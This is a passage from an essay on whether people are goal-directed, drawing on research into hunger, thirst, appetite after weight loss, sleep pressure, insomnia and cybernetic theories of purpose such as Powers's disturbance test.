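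Hunger seems to steer behaviour largely by changing how rewarding things are. It can't work by setting off one fixed movement, since hungry people get food in many different ways. Physiologists call this change in reward alliesthesia, and *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* gives some examples: food is more rewarding when we are hungry, warmth when we are cold, and even seawater when we are short of sodium. A need can also make things associated with a reward more attractive, which may be why it is harder to walk past a bakery before lunch than after.

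Bodily needs can also be unpleasant. *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* reports that stimulating thirst neurons seems to put mice in a state they would rather avoid. A thirsty mouse may therefore drink partly because water has become more rewarding and partly to get rid of the thirst.

When food reaches the gut, the gut releases hormones that help to end the meal, such as cholecystokinin and GLP-1 (the one that weight-loss drugs such as semaglutide imitate). Some neurons in the brainstem also produce cholecystokinin, and *Preclinical models for obesity research* reports that these neurons can suppress hunger even in mice that have been fasting. So an animal can stop eating while its body is still short of energy.

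### Eating more without knowing why

Measuring how strongly appetite resists weight loss requires people who lose weight without trying, since dieters deliberately eat less. In *How Strongly Does Appetite Counter Weight Loss?*, Polidori, Hall and colleagues (2016) used data from a year-long trial of canagliflozin, a diabetes drug that makes people lose sugar in their urine. Of the people they studied, the trial had randomly given 153 the drug and 89 a placebo, without telling them which. Nobody was on a diet, and those taking the drug had no direct way to notice the calories they were losing.

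People on the drug lost about eight pounds (3.6 kg) on average, less than the lost sugar alone would predict. The researchers used a mathematical model of the body's energy use to estimate that people ate about 100 kcal more per day for each kilogram they had lost. The body also burns less energy after weight loss, but *Weight Loss Leads to Strong Increase in Appetite*, a report on the findings by the US health institute NIDDK, describes the change in appetite as the stronger effect.

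For example, suppose someone's weight is steady when they eat 2,500 kcal a day, and they then lose 5 kg. Their appetite rises by about 100 kcal a day for each kg lost, so they now feel like eating about 3,000 kcal a day. A diet of 2,000 kcal a day is then 1,000 kcal less than they feel like eating, although it is only 500 kcal less than they used to eat.

Hall later turned this into a simple equation in *Physiology of the Weight Loss Plateau*:

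ΔI = −P − kΔW

Here ΔI is the change in how much someone eats per day, P is the strength of whatever is making them eat less, ΔW is their change in weight and k is the strength of the appetite feedback, which Hall put at 95 kcal a day per kilogram. Suppose a dieter first cuts 800 kcal a day, so P = 800. Once they have lost 5 kg, ΔI = −800 + 475 = −325, so they are eating only 325 kcal a day less than before the diet. They may blame a loss of willpower, even though their effort, P, hasn't changed.

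People in the drug trial were even less able to explain their behaviour. They ate more, which partly made up for the sugar they lost in their urine, but they couldn't have given that loss as the reason. If asked why they took a second helping, they might have said that the food was good. As with the students who named a detergent, only a comparison between groups could reveal the cause.

That conclusion depends on a calculation, because nobody measured what the people in the trial ate. *Central Responses to SGLT2 Inhibition*, a review of drugs of this type, warns against treating calculated intake as measured appetite, and mentions a 24-week trial of a similar drug that found no consistent change in how hungry people felt or in their gut hormones. In *No evidence of compensatory changes in energy balance*, Boyland, Kemp and colleagues (2023) gave people with diabetes another such drug and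 a placebo at different times, and found no evidence that the participants made up for the lost calories.

After a loss of 2 kg, though, the estimate implies only about 200 extra kcal a day, which is hard to detect because people's eating varies a good deal from day to day. Experiments on mice give more direct support. *Exploring the disconnect* reports that mice on canagliflozin ate about 40% more and didn't lose weight, while mice given the drug and a fixed amount of food lost weight. The same review reports that people taking a related drug lost about 3 kg instead of the predicted 11 kg and ended up eating about 270 kcal a day more than at the start. That is about 90 kcal per kilogram, close to Hall's figure. Weight loss probably increases appetite, but the size of the effect is less certain.

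### Is there a set point for body weight?

If appetite rises as weight falls, the body may have a set point for weight, much as a thermostat has one for temperature. *Weight Reduction with GLP-1 Agonists and Paths for Discontinuation* traces the idea to Kennedy, who suggested that fat tissue produces a signal that the brain uses to keep body fat at a target level. The idea became popular in the 1990s, when researchers discovered leptin, but the mechanism is still unclear. *Recent advances in understanding body weight homeostasis in humans* (Müller, Geisler and colleagues, 2018) says that there is no agreed theory of how the body controls its weight, and that large population studies don't consistently show that it does.

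*The unidentified hormonal defense against weight gain* argues that the body resists gaining weight. People eat many tons of food in midlife but often gain only about 10 kg, so their energy intake and use differ by only about 0.2%. When researchers overfeed animals through a tube, the animals voluntarily eat less, and they continue to do so after the overfeeding stops, until their weight returns to normal. Two overfed rhesus monkeys ate nothing for up to 35 days.

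The 0.2% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. A heavier body burns more energy, so someone who starts eating an extra 100 kcal a day will gain weight only until their body burns that much more. Their weight then stays steady at what researchers call a settling point, without anything in the brain comparing it with a target. This could also explain why people regain weight when they stop taking a weight-loss drug, which *Perspectives on human adipose tissue* presents as support for a set point. But this kind of settling point can't explain why an overfed monkey refuses food.

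John Speakman has suggested a compromise, in which the body resists weight changes only below a lower limit and above an upper one. *Obesity: an evolutionary context* explains why natural selection might have favoured this. Thin animals are more likely to starve and fat ones to be caught by predators, and over a wide range of weights these two risks roughly cancel out. Keeping to one exact weight would then bring little advantage. However, *The dual hypothesis of homeostatic body weight regulation* points out that nobody knows what keeps people's weight below the upper limit.

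The drug trial is a problem for this compromise if the range between the limits is wide. People's estimated appetite rose in proportion to the weight they lost, and they lost less than 4 kg on average. They might all have been near their lower limits to begin with, but we would need an independent way to locate those limits. Defenders of the set point have also made their claim less strict. *Metabolic and appetitive regulation of adipocyte mass during treatment of obesity* describes the set point as a narrow range rather than a single value, so part of the remaining dispute is about how wide the range is.

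A set point can also be just a way of describing a system. Keramati and Gutkin (2014) point out in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* that any system that settles at some value can be described mathematically as if it were reducing its distance from a set point. So even if a set point fits someone's weight perfectly, their brain may not store a target weight. This is a little like Shah's construction, which gives a utility function for anything that behaves. Someone can also look for dinner every evening whether or not their brain stores a target weight.

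### Thirst ends before the water arrives

A thirsty animal stops drinking well before its blood is back to normal, and by then it has drunk about the right amount. Simple feedback from the blood would control drinking badly, because water takes tens of minutes to change the blood. An animal that kept drinking until its blood was back to normal would drink far too much.

Zimmerman and colleagues found that when thirsty mice got water, the activity of their thirst neurons began to drop at the first lick and fell sharply within a minute. It levelled off whenever the mice paused, and the mice stopped drinking when it returned to normal. Five minutes after the mice got water, their blood had hardly changed.

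The researchers then tested what the neurons were reacting to. Seeing water without being able to drink it had no effect, nor did licking an empty bottle hundreds of times. Very salty water reduced the activity at first, as plain water did, but the activity rose again after about a minute. So the mouth or throat seems to send a quick signal that the animal is swallowing liquid, followed by a check on how salty the liquid is. The researchers suspected that the check came from the gullet or stomach, and later experiments found that the gut does send the brain such a signal.

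Cold water reduced the activity more per lick than warm water did, and cold, dry metal in the mouth reduced it too. This may be why sucking on ice chips relieves thirst so quickly. An animal can therefore feel less thirsty without being any less dehydrated.

Eating has the opposite effect. When hungry mice started eating, their thirst neurons became more active straight away, before the food had made their blood more concentrated. Silencing the neurons made the mice drink much less with their meals but didn't change how much they ate. Eating and drinking also change the release of vasopressin, a hormone that makes the kidneys save water, before there is any detectable change in the blood (Yang, Wang and Oka, 2021, *Predicting changes in osmolality*).

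Hunger neurons react even sooner. Zachary Knight's laboratory, which also ran the thirst experiments, found that they become less active when a mouse sees and smells food, well before it eats (Kavli Foundation, *New Understanding of Thirst Emerges from Brain Study*). *A food-sensitive olfactory circuit drives anticipatory satiety* describes another group of neurons, which food smells activate. Mice eat less when researchers activate these neurons artificially.

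The sight of food quiets a hungry mouse's hunger neurons, but the mouse still eats, partly because these neurons have a lasting effect. When researchers stimulated them for a while and stopped before giving the mice any food, the mice still ate more than usual. Stimulating thirst neurons for an hour beforehand had no such effect on drinking. In *Sustained NPY signaling enables AgRP neurons to drive feeding*, Chen, Essner and colleagues (2019) trace the lasting effect to neuropeptide Y, a chemical that the hunger neurons release.

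### Acting ahead of need

People often eat before they need to. Someone with a long train journey ahead may have lunch at eleven, although they aren't hungry yet and their body isn't short of anything. Feedback can't explain this, because there is no departure from the set point to correct.

In allostasis, the body predicts a demand and prepares for it before the demand upsets the body's balance. Keramati and Gutkin describe an example from a 1980 experiment. Every day for eight days, researchers gave rats a signal and then injected them with alcohol, which lowers body temperature. The drop in temperature gradually disappeared over those days. On the ninth day, the researchers gave the signal without the alcohol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal. The rats' bodies had learned to warm up at the signal to offset the cooling from the alcohol.

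In the usual theory of allostasis, an expected demand shifts the set point, so the body starts to respond early. Keramati and Gutkin object that the theory treats these early responses as reflexes, like shivering at a signal that the room is about to get cold. They predict that animals can also learn to act in advance, for example by pressing a lever for warmth when they get the signal. People do this when they put on a coat before going out.

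### How much four units of food are worth

Keramati and Gutkin wanted to explain how needs like hunger and thirst could produce flexible behaviour. Most theories of learning assume that animals seek rewards, but don't explain why food is rewarding, or why it is more rewarding to a hungry animal. In Keramati and Gutkin's model, a reward is whatever brings the body closer to its set points.

The model starts with a quantity called drive, D, which grows with the distance between the body's present state and its set point. If we consider only food and make drive equal to the squared deficit, then

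D = (h* − h)²

where h* is the set point and h is the present level. The reward of eating is the amount by which it reduces drive:

reward = D before eating − D after eating

Suppose a snack contains four units of food.

| Deficit before the snack | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 36 | 64 |
| 4 | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 16 | −16 |

A four-unit snack gives four times as much reward at a deficit of 10 as at a deficit of 4. At a deficit of 2, it gives no reward, because it takes the animal from two units below the set point to two units above it. An animal that starts with a deficit of 10 and keeps eating these snacks gets rewards of 64, 32 and then 0, so it has no reason to eat the third.

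Keramati and Gutkin's full equation combines several needs:

D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

The numbers n and m control how quickly drive grows and how needs affect one another. If n = 4 and m = 2, drive is still the squared deficit when the animal lacks only food, so the snack is worth 64 at a deficit of 10. But if the animal also has a water deficit of 10, the snack lowers drive only from about 141 to 106, so it is worth about 35. Thirst makes food less rewarding here, which fits evidence that one strong need can weaken the motivation to satisfy another.

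The model also connects seeking rewards with keeping the body in balance. Suppose that drive starts at D₀ and takes the values D₁, D₂ and so on until it reaches zero, and that each reward counts for a fraction γ of what it would have been worth one step earlier. The total reward is

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

which we can rearrange as

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

D₀ is fixed, so an animal can increase the total only by keeping later values of D low. If γ is 0.9, an animal with a deficit of 10 gets a total reward of 100 by eating enough to remove it at once. If it lets the deficit grow to 12 before removing it, it gets −44 and then 0.9 × 144, a total of 85.6. If later rewards counted as much as earlier ones, it would get 100 either way and gain nothing by avoiding the larger deficit. An animal that simply seeks rewards will therefore keep its body in balance, even if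 it doesn't know that it is doing so.

This also explains why acting early can help. Suppose alcohol is about to lower a rat's temperature by two degrees. If the rat does nothing, its drive will rise from 0 to 4. If it first warms up by one degree, its drive will rise to 1 now and will still be 1 after the alcohol takes effect, because the rat will then be only one degree below the set point.

### Taste, overeating and the limits of the model

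An animal can't wait for digestion to find out whether a meal was worth eating, so Keramati and Gutkin suggest that it estimates the benefit from taste and smell. In an experiment they describe, thirsty animals learned to peck a key that put water in their mouths, but not one that put the same amount directly into their stomachs. Yet water in the stomach did make them less thirsty, and how much they drank before stopping depended on the total amount they received by either route. This suggests that what makes an action worth repeating can differ from what satisfies the need. Estimating benefit from taste would also explain why animals like saccharin, which tastes like sugar but provides no energy.

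People also eat dessert when they are full. To account for this, Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus, T, to the reward of very tasty food. If T is 8, the snack that was worth nothing at a deficit of 2 is now worth 8, so the animal eats it and goes past its set point.

The bonus makes the model fit more behaviour but also makes it harder to disprove, because someone could explain any amount of overeating by choosing a big enough T. Without the bonus, the model makes risky predictions, such as that a large enough helping will be worth less than a small one. Still, the model is much better than the utility function for the twitching robot, because researchers can measure an animal's deficit before it acts and then check whether it acts as the model predicts. Keramati and Gutkin also acknowledge that the model covers only rewards that correspond to something the body regulates, so it doesn't explain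 why people want company or new experiences.

### When a disgusting taste becomes attractive

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested whether an animal can want something it has only ever found disgusting, before trying it again. They used 12 rats and a salt solution about three times as salty as seawater. Whenever one metal lever came out of the wall, a tube put some of this solution into the rat's mouth. A second lever came with sugar water, and a third with nothing. The rats soon learned to turn away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

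After at least 50 pairings of the lever with the salt, the researchers injected the rats with drugs that produce the same brain signals as a sodium shortage. Laboratory rats get plenty of salt in their food, so they had almost certainly never been in this state. The next day, the researchers brought out the levers without giving the rats anything to taste.

The rats approached the salt lever the first time they saw it after the injections, then sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. They were no keener on the sugar lever than before, and still ignored the lever that came with nothing, so the injections hadn't just made them more active. When the researchers later gave them the very salty solution, the rats licked their lips and paws as they would for something sweet. Some days later, when their sodium was back to normal, they lost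 much of their interest in the salt lever, although they hadn't tasted the solution in the meantime.

This is a problem for theories in which an animal simply stores how good or bad something has been. Under such theories, the rats should have kept avoiding the lever until they found out that salt now tasted good, because all their experiences with it had been bad. The rats had to learn that the lever went with a salty taste, but not that salt was worth having when they were short of it. *Parallels and Overlap* reports that even animals that have never come across concentrated salt water drink it eagerly as soon as they are short of sodium.

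Keramati and Gutkin's model can explain the change if the rat remembers what the lever signals and recalculates its value. If the lever signals four units of salt, it is worth −16 to a rat with no deficit and 64 to a rat with a deficit of 10. A rat that had stored only the value −16 would still run away from the lever. Robinson and Berridge prefer a different model, in which the brain's current state directly changes how attractive a remembered cue is. Either way, the rats must have remembered the taste separately from how much they had disliked it.

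Even if the rats remembered the taste of salt, their behaviour doesn't seem to have been goal-directed in the narrow sense, because the salt had arrived whether or not they pressed the lever. The rats that nibbled the lever seem to have been attracted to the lever itself, much as a hungry person might stare at a picture of a burger.

Robinson and Berridge contrast their result with earlier experiments in which rats had to act to get salt. Rats short of sodium for the first time often didn't act until they had tasted salt in that state. In some other experiments, rats pressed a lever more as soon as they were short of sodium, but the lever had always been paired with salt, so they may just have been attracted to the lever. A new need can therefore make an animal want something at once, even if it doesn't know how to get it. Someone who craves crisps after a long run may reach for the packet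 on a friend's desk without thinking, but if the packet is empty, they can go to the shop.

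## Is sleep something people pursue as a goal?

A tired person can't decide to fall asleep the way a hungry person can decide to eat. They can only go to bed, turn off the light and wait for sleep to happen. Even trying hard doesn't always work, since drivers sometimes fall asleep while trying to stay awake and people with insomnia lie awake while trying to sleep.

### Sleep pressure and the daily clock

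Alexander Borbély developed the best-known explanation of when people fall asleep and wake up. In *The two-process model of sleep regulation*, Borbély (2022) recalls the key experiment, in which researchers kept rats awake for 24 hours and let them sleep just as their active period began. The slow brain waves that mark deep sleep increased at once, then again about 12 hours later. Sleep seemed to depend on two processes, one tied to how long the rats had been awake and the other to the time of day.

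Borbély called the first one Process S. S is the pressure to sleep, which rises while a person is awake and falls while they are asleep. On a scale from 0 to 1, the equations in *Mathematical models for sleep-wake dynamics* (2013) come to

awake: S = 1 − (1 − S₀)e^(−t/18.2)

asleep: S = S₀e^(−t/4.2)

where S₀ is the pressure at the start and t is the number of hours since then. After 4.2 hours of sleep, the pressure has fallen to about 37% of its starting value. After 18.2 hours awake, the gap between the pressure and its maximum of 1 has shrunk to 37% of what it was.

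The second process, C, is a daily clock in the brain. People fall asleep when S rises to an upper threshold and wake when it falls to a lower one, and the clock moves both thresholds up and down:

upper threshold = U + aC

lower threshold = L + aC

C varies between −1 and 1 over 24 hours. One example in *The complexity and commonness of the two-process model of sleep regulation* (Skeldon and Dijk, 2025) uses U = 0.67, L = 0.17 and a = 0.12. The upper threshold then moves between 0.55 and 0.79, and the lower one between 0.05 and 0.29.

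Suppose someone is awake for 16 hours and asleep for 8 every day. Their sleep pressure settles into a cycle, rising from about 0.09 to 0.62 and falling back. If they then stay awake for 40 hours, it reaches

1 − 0.907 × e^(−40/18.2) ≈ 0.90

and the time it takes to get back to 0.09 is

4.2 × ln(0.899/0.093) ≈ 9.5 hours.

After missing a whole night, people need only about an hour and a half more sleep than usual, because the pressure to sleep falls fastest when it is highest. Borbély's explanation is that they can make up for lost sleep by sleeping more deeply instead of longer.

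Both time constants date from the 1980s. Dijk (2026), in *Human data at odds and in confirmation of the two-process model*, traces the 4.2 hours to brain-wave recordings taken before and after people stayed awake for 40.5 hours. According to *Optimization of light exposure and sleep schedule for circadian rhythm entrainment*, the constants come from only eight people. Later estimates of the time constant for the fall are shorter, at about 2.2 to 2.6 hours.

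Dijk has also corrected the original model's account of the body clock, which assumed that the clock's push towards wakefulness peaked in the afternoon. Researchers tested this by having people live on, for example, 28-hour days, so that bedtime fell at every point in the clock's cycle. They found that the push peaks at about ten in the evening, and that the clock favours sleep most at about five or six in the morning. The clock therefore helps people stay awake when their sleep pressure is high, and stay asleep when most of the pressure has gone.

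### Sleeping after a night without sleep

Measured recovery sleep is somewhat longer than the model predicts. In *Effects of Partial and Acute Total Sleep Deprivation on Performance* (2012), 36 young adults spent ten hours in bed each night for a week and averaged 8.56 hours of sleep a day. After staying awake for 39 hours, they had 12 hours in bed and slept 10.86 of them. That is well over 9.5 hours, but they had already been sleeping more than eight hours a day. Given their own sleeping times, the equations predict about 10.2 hours, 40 minutes less than they slept.

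The same people also spent a week with only six hours in bed each night and lost nearly 20 hours of sleep. After 41 hours awake, they slept just 20 minutes longer than they had in the other condition. The 12-hour limit may have cut some people's sleep short, but people still don't seem to make up lost sleep hour for hour.

How long people sleep also depends on when they go to bed. When Dijk kept young people awake for 36 hours and sent them to bed at seven in the evening, they slept for 12 to 16 hours. But some other young people, who had missed no sleep, slept for 15 hours when they went to bed at midnight and were told to sleep as long as possible. The equations for S can't explain that on their own, so the length of one night's sleep is a poor measure of how much someone needed.

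Slow waves are an imperfect measure too. When people sleep for only a few hours a night, their slow waves soon level off, but they keep getting worse at tests of attention and other abilities. After one good night, their slow waves are back to normal, but some abilities take days to recover. Dijk has come to dislike the phrase "sleep homeostasis". He points out that drinking keeps the body's water in balance, but nobody talks about "drinking homeostasis". On this view, sleep, like drinking, keeps something other than itself in balance, and researchers should ask what that is.

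### What sleep pressure might be

Sarnataro, Velasco and colleagues (2025), in *Mitochondrial origins of the pressure to sleep*, studied how staying awake changes a group of neurons that bring on sleep in fruit flies. They kept flies awake for 12 hours overnight and measured gene activity in individual brain cells. In the sleep neurons, almost all the genes that became more active were for mitochondria, the parts of a cell that use oxygen to turn food into ATP, the cell's fuel.

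One proposal is that sleep pressure is a surplus of electrons. While a fly is awake, other neurons keep its sleep neurons quiet, so the sleep neurons use little ATP. But electrons from food keep entering their mitochondria. Some leak out and react with oxygen, and the products damage fats in the cell. A protein attached to one of the neuron's channels responds to this damage by making the neuron fire more readily, which sends the fly to sleep. Firing uses ATP, and the mitochondria use up surplus electrons as they replace it.

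The researchers tested this by changing the electron surplus directly. They gave the sleep neurons a protein that makes mitochondria use more electrons to produce the same amount of ATP, and the flies slept less. They also gave the neurons a pump that uses light to power ATP production. Turning on the light left more electrons unused, and the flies slept more. This is good evidence that the surplus causes sleep in flies and doesn't just accompany being awake.

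It is much weaker evidence about people. Sarnataro and colleagues mention that mammals that use more oxygen for their weight tend to sleep more, and that overwhelming tiredness is common in people with mitochondrial disease. Both facts fit the theory, but also fit many others. Flies may also be a poor guide to people's sleep. *Most sleep does not serve a vital function* (Geissmann, Beckwith and Gilestro, 2019) found that some normal flies hardly sleep at all, and that the daily clock contributes more to flies' sleep pressure than time awake does.

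Even in flies, there may be more than one kind of sleep pressure. *Brain Transcriptomics Across Diverse Sleep-Wake Manipulations Reveals Multiple Homeostatic Pathways in Drosophila* (2026) compared several ways of keeping flies awake or making them sleep and found no single strong genetic marker of sleep pressure. But it measured whole brains, so it could easily have missed the pattern that Sarnataro and colleagues found, which was undetectable outside the sleep neurons.

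Mice are closer to people. *Wake-activated neuronal populations that regulate sleep drive* (Joo, Diester and colleagues, 2026) reports that some neurons in two areas of the mouse brain become more active the longer a mouse stays awake. Switching them on made rested mice sleep two to three times as much, and more deeply. When the researchers permanently quietened two types of cell in one of the areas, the mice spent nearly 70% less time in non-REM sleep, which includes deep sleep. When the researchers kept these mice awake, the mice stopped trying to sleep and didn't catch up afterwards.

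About 17% of these mice died, perhaps from lack of sleep. The rest stayed active and still remembered a place where they had received shocks two weeks earlier. Joo and colleagues suggest that the survivors built up less sleep pressure rather than tolerating more of it. If the others did die from lack of sleep, an animal can need sleep without feeling the urge to sleep, much as a mouse will drink when it needs no water if its thirst neurons are stimulated.

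### Falling asleep and getting ready for it

Falling asleep fits the broad sense of "goal-directed" fairly well. Whether someone has been awake for 16 hours or 40, sleeping reduces their need for sleep to about the same level, and if a noise wakes them early in the night, they usually fall asleep again. It doesn't fit the narrow sense, because a driver can nod off on the motorway despite knowing they could crash and badly wanting not to.

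People can influence sleep indirectly, though. Borbély and his colleagues assumed that warmth, darkness, lying down and being away from other people lower the upper threshold, so that sleep comes sooner. Skeldon and Dijk mention that light, coffee and motivation may also shift it. Closing the curtains and looking for another blanket in a cold hotel room is therefore goal-directed in both senses. It helps bring on sleep, and people do it because they want to sleep and expect it to help. They wouldn't bother if they had to leave for the airport in ten minutes.

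Mice get ready for sleep too. In *Sleep loss suppresses the motivation to prepare for sleep*, Freitag, El-Tawil and colleagues (2025) took away mice's nests and left strips of cotton in another part of the cage. The mice shredded the cotton and built new nests at the time of day when they usually sleep, but took little interest in it at the start of their active period. Mice kept awake for two to six hours built much worse nests and fell asleep sooner. Stress doesn't seem to explain the worse nests, since mice that had just been confined in a tube for half an hour built nests as good as usual.

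Mice prepare less for sleep when they need it more. Williams and Van der Veen (2026), in *Sleep need outcompetes preparation*, call nest-building goal-directed and think that tired mice may be unable to stay awake long enough to finish, since they often started a nest and then gave up. Nest-building is at least goal-directed in the broad sense, because the mice gathered new material from a new place to replace what they had lost. It also has some benefit, since *Somatostatin neurons in prefrontal cortex initiate sleep-preparatory behavior and sleep* reports that mice sleep in fragments if they can't build nests. But Freitag and colleagues didn't check whether mice would stop building if a nest became useless to them, so we don't know whether nest-building is goal-directed in the narrow sense.

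### Setting alarms and staying up late

People also act to cut their sleep short. Someone who sets an alarm for five o'clock to catch a flight expects to sleep through otherwise, and if the airline cancels the flight they will turn the alarm off. This is a clear case of the narrow sense, but the goal is to catch the flight, and it works against sleep. Skeldon and Dijk's version of the model shows why it can be so unpleasant. If the alarm goes off while sleep pressure is still above the upper threshold, the person has to make an effort to stay awake until the clock's push towards wakefulness grows later in the day. (Hitting the snooze button before they are properly awake may be just a habit.)

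Many people stay up later than they meant to. In *Bedtime procrastination*, Kroese, De Ridder and colleagues (2014) define the term as failing to go to bed at the intended time when nothing outside the person prevents it. In *Sleepless in Germany* (2026), each extra point on a scale of bedtime procrastination was associated with about 22 minutes less sleep a night. *An Exploratory Study on Sleep Procrastination* (2020) points out that people say they enjoy sleep, so they don't seem to be avoiding sleep itself.

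One explanation is that people run out of self-control by the evening. Kamphorst, Nauts and colleagues (2018), in *Too Depleted to Turn In*, asked 218 people about the previous day, and those who had tried to resist more desires had put off going to bed for longer. But people reported both the desires and the delay afterwards, and someone who is annoyed with themselves for staying up may remember more temptations. Kühnel, Syrek and Dreher (2018), in *Why Don't You Go to Bed on Time?*, question the self-control explanation and point to differences in people's body clocks. Dijk's finding about the evening gives this some support. If the push towards wakefulness peaks at about ten, people who plan to be in bed by then will be trying to sleep when they least feel like it. For people with late body clocks, the peak probably comes later.

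Putting off bedtime isn't directed at sleep in either sense. It may be directed at something else, such as finding out how a film ends, or it may be a habit, as when someone keeps scrolling on their phone without enjoying it. If someone told their partner at dinner that they wanted an early night and then stayed up, they can't have made up that intention the next morning. But some people who say in a questionnaire that they had meant to go to bed at eleven may have decided so only afterwards.

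### Trying to sleep

About 10% of people have insomnia, according to *Paradoxical intention as a treatment for insomnia disorder* (2024). Many of them go to bed early or stay in bed late to get as much sleep as they can, and *Management of adult insomnia in Australia* (2026) warns that this can make the insomnia worse. Spending extra time in bed is still goal-directed in the narrow sense, because they do it to get more sleep and mistakenly expect it to work.

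Trying to sleep may contribute to insomnia. *Neurophysiological Parameters Influencing Sleep–Wake Discrepancy in Insomnia Disorder* (2024) describes a theory by Colin Espie and colleagues, in which people who worry about sleep start to pay attention to it, then intend to sleep, and then make an effort to. The theory holds that each step interferes with a process that is automatic in good sleepers. People who try harder to sleep tend to have worse insomnia, but that could be because bad sleepers have more reason to try.

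A treatment from the 1970s offers a better test. In paradoxical intention, a therapist tells patients to lie in bed and try to stay awake for as long as possible. If effort keeps people awake, those who stop trying to sleep should fall asleep faster, and they do. *Diagnosis and treatment of chronic insomnia* (2010) reports moderate effects of 0.63 to 0.73 standard deviations on how quickly people fall asleep, and smaller effects of 0.10 to 0.46 on how long they sleep. The treatment may work by making people less anxious, so it doesn't show that the intention to sleep keeps people awake by itself. Patients who know why they are trying to stay awake presumably still want to sleep, and are pursuing it less directly.

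People with insomnia have sleep as a goal in the narrow sense and often fail to reach it, while the body of a driver who falls asleep at the wheel reaches a state that the driver is trying to avoid. If people only made up the desire to sleep after they had slept, it would be hard to explain why someone who has been awake all night wanted so much to sleep.

### Which part of the respondent's claim sleep supports

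The respondent points to the more complicated things people do so that they can sleep. These are better evidence that people pursue goals than sleep itself, because people change them to suit the circumstances. A parent whose baby wakes at five may go to bed at nine, ask their partner to take the next night, or move the cot into another room. Sleep itself is weak evidence because it happens without anyone choosing it and can happen against their will. It does show that the body regulates something, whatever people say about it, though nobody yet knows what that is in people.

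## Is keeping the body in balance enough for having a goal?

The respondent on LessWrong took it as obvious that people who keep eating and sleeping have goals. The implied argument is roughly that people reliably return their bodies to certain states, varying how they do it to suit the circumstances, and that this is acting towards a goal. On this argument, people are goal-directed whether or not they can say why they did what they did.

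People mostly do restore their bodies to balance, at least when they need food, water or warmth. A thirsty person will drink from a tap, a bottle or a stream. But a marble in a bowl also returns to the bottom wherever we let go of it, and we don't think it is trying to get there. So whether keeping the body in balance is enough for having a goal depends on what kind of restoring, if any, counts as pursuing one.

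### Torpedoes, clocks and glasses of water

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a machine that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. As Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, this work led to a short paper, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943). The paper proposed understanding purpose as negative feedback, in which a system uses its remaining distance from its goal to correct what it does next.

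This account distinguishes having a purpose from serving someone else's. A clock serves its designer's purpose, but its hands aren't moving towards any final position. A gun doesn't aim itself, but a torpedo that steers by signals from its target ship does, and it will turn if the ship turns. The sceptic's bottle cap has no goal on this account, because it doesn't correct anything.

Rosenblueth and colleagues thought the same idea explained voluntary movement. Someone who lifts a glass of water to their mouth chooses to drink, but not which muscles to contract or how hard. In some patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement, the hand swings further and further as the glass nears the mouth, until the water spills. A machine that overcorrects behaves in much the same way. The three concluded that the purpose of a voluntary act is "not a matter of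 arbitrary interpretation but a physiological fact".

The patients are good evidence that people rely on feedback to carry out their purposes. But they don't show that a purpose consists only of feedback, because the patient who spills the water wanted a drink as much as anyone else.

### Keeping out the marble

The philosopher Ernest Nagel looked for marks of goal-directedness that would apply to people, kidneys and machines. *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby, 2024) explains the two main ones, plasticity and persistence. A system has plasticity if it reaches an outcome from different starting positions or by different routes. It has persistence if it compensates when something disturbs it. Together these come close to the broad sense of "goal-directed", and the body's temperature control has both. It keeps a person near 37°C in a cold kitchen or a warm office, and if the boiler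 breaks, shivering makes up for some of the heat they lose.

The marble seems to have both as well. It reaches the bottom of the bowl from any point on the side, and if someone nudges it, it rolls back. Nagel therefore added a condition to exclude systems that reach an outcome by simple physical law. Roughly, the disturbance and the response must be able to vary independently, as a hot day and the activity of someone's kidneys can. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, finds this condition somewhat obscure. Rosenblueth and colleagues exclude the marble more simply, by asking where the energy comes from. Whoever pushes the marble up the side supplies all the energy it rolls back with, but a thirsty person walks to the tap using their own energy.

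### Powers's test: push it and see

William Powers, who applied control engineering to psychology, argued in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* (1978) that people control what they sense rather than what they do. He thought most psychologists had mistakenly focused on what people do. For example, a driver in a gusty crosswind keeps turning the wheel, and a record of those turns would look erratic, but the driver's view of the lane stays steady.

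One of Powers's examples shows why it is hard to explain such behaviour as a mere reaction. A bird whose eyes don't move in its head turns its head to follow a bug. If it follows the bug perfectly, the bug's image hardly moves across its eye, so there is almost no movement for it to react to. The bird seems to be keeping the image still by turning its head as much as needed.

This suggests a test for what someone is controlling:

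1. Guess what they might be keeping steady.
2. Disturb it, and work out how far it would move if nobody resisted.
3. See how far it actually moves.
4. If it moves much less than it should, check that the person's own actions are holding it in place and that they can sense it.

Suppose that a disturbance would move something by d on its own, and that it actually moves by e. If the person produces a correction of G for every unit it moves, then

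e = d − Ge, so e = d / (1 + G)

When G is zero, the disturbance has its full effect and the guess was wrong. In Powers's experiments, people used a stick to control a bar of light on a screen while a computer pushed the bar up and down at random. G was typically at least 30, so at most about 3% of the disturbance remained.

The test can also reveal which state a person prefers. Experimenters usually ask people to keep the bar on a mark, but someone could just as easily keep it slightly above the mark, as a pilot might hold a plane's nose below the horizon to lose height. An observer who assumed the mark was the goal would see a constant error. Powers calls the preferred value the reference signal, and says "purpose" is another name for it.

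The test works whether or not the person can explain what they are doing, and the homeostatic argument depends on this. A diabetes drug was predicted to take off about 11 kg but took off only about 3 kg, mostly because people ate more. This comes close to being an example of the test, though nobody designed it as one. About 27% of the disturbance remained, so the gain of the control loop, G, was about 2.7. People seem to control their weight, but far more loosely than they control a bar on a screen.

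Powers also worked out what should happen when an animal presses a lever for food. Suppose that a rat controls how much food it gets, that it settles at r pellets a minute, and that each pellet costs n presses. If an experimenter adds f free pellets a minute, then

presses per minute = n(r − f)

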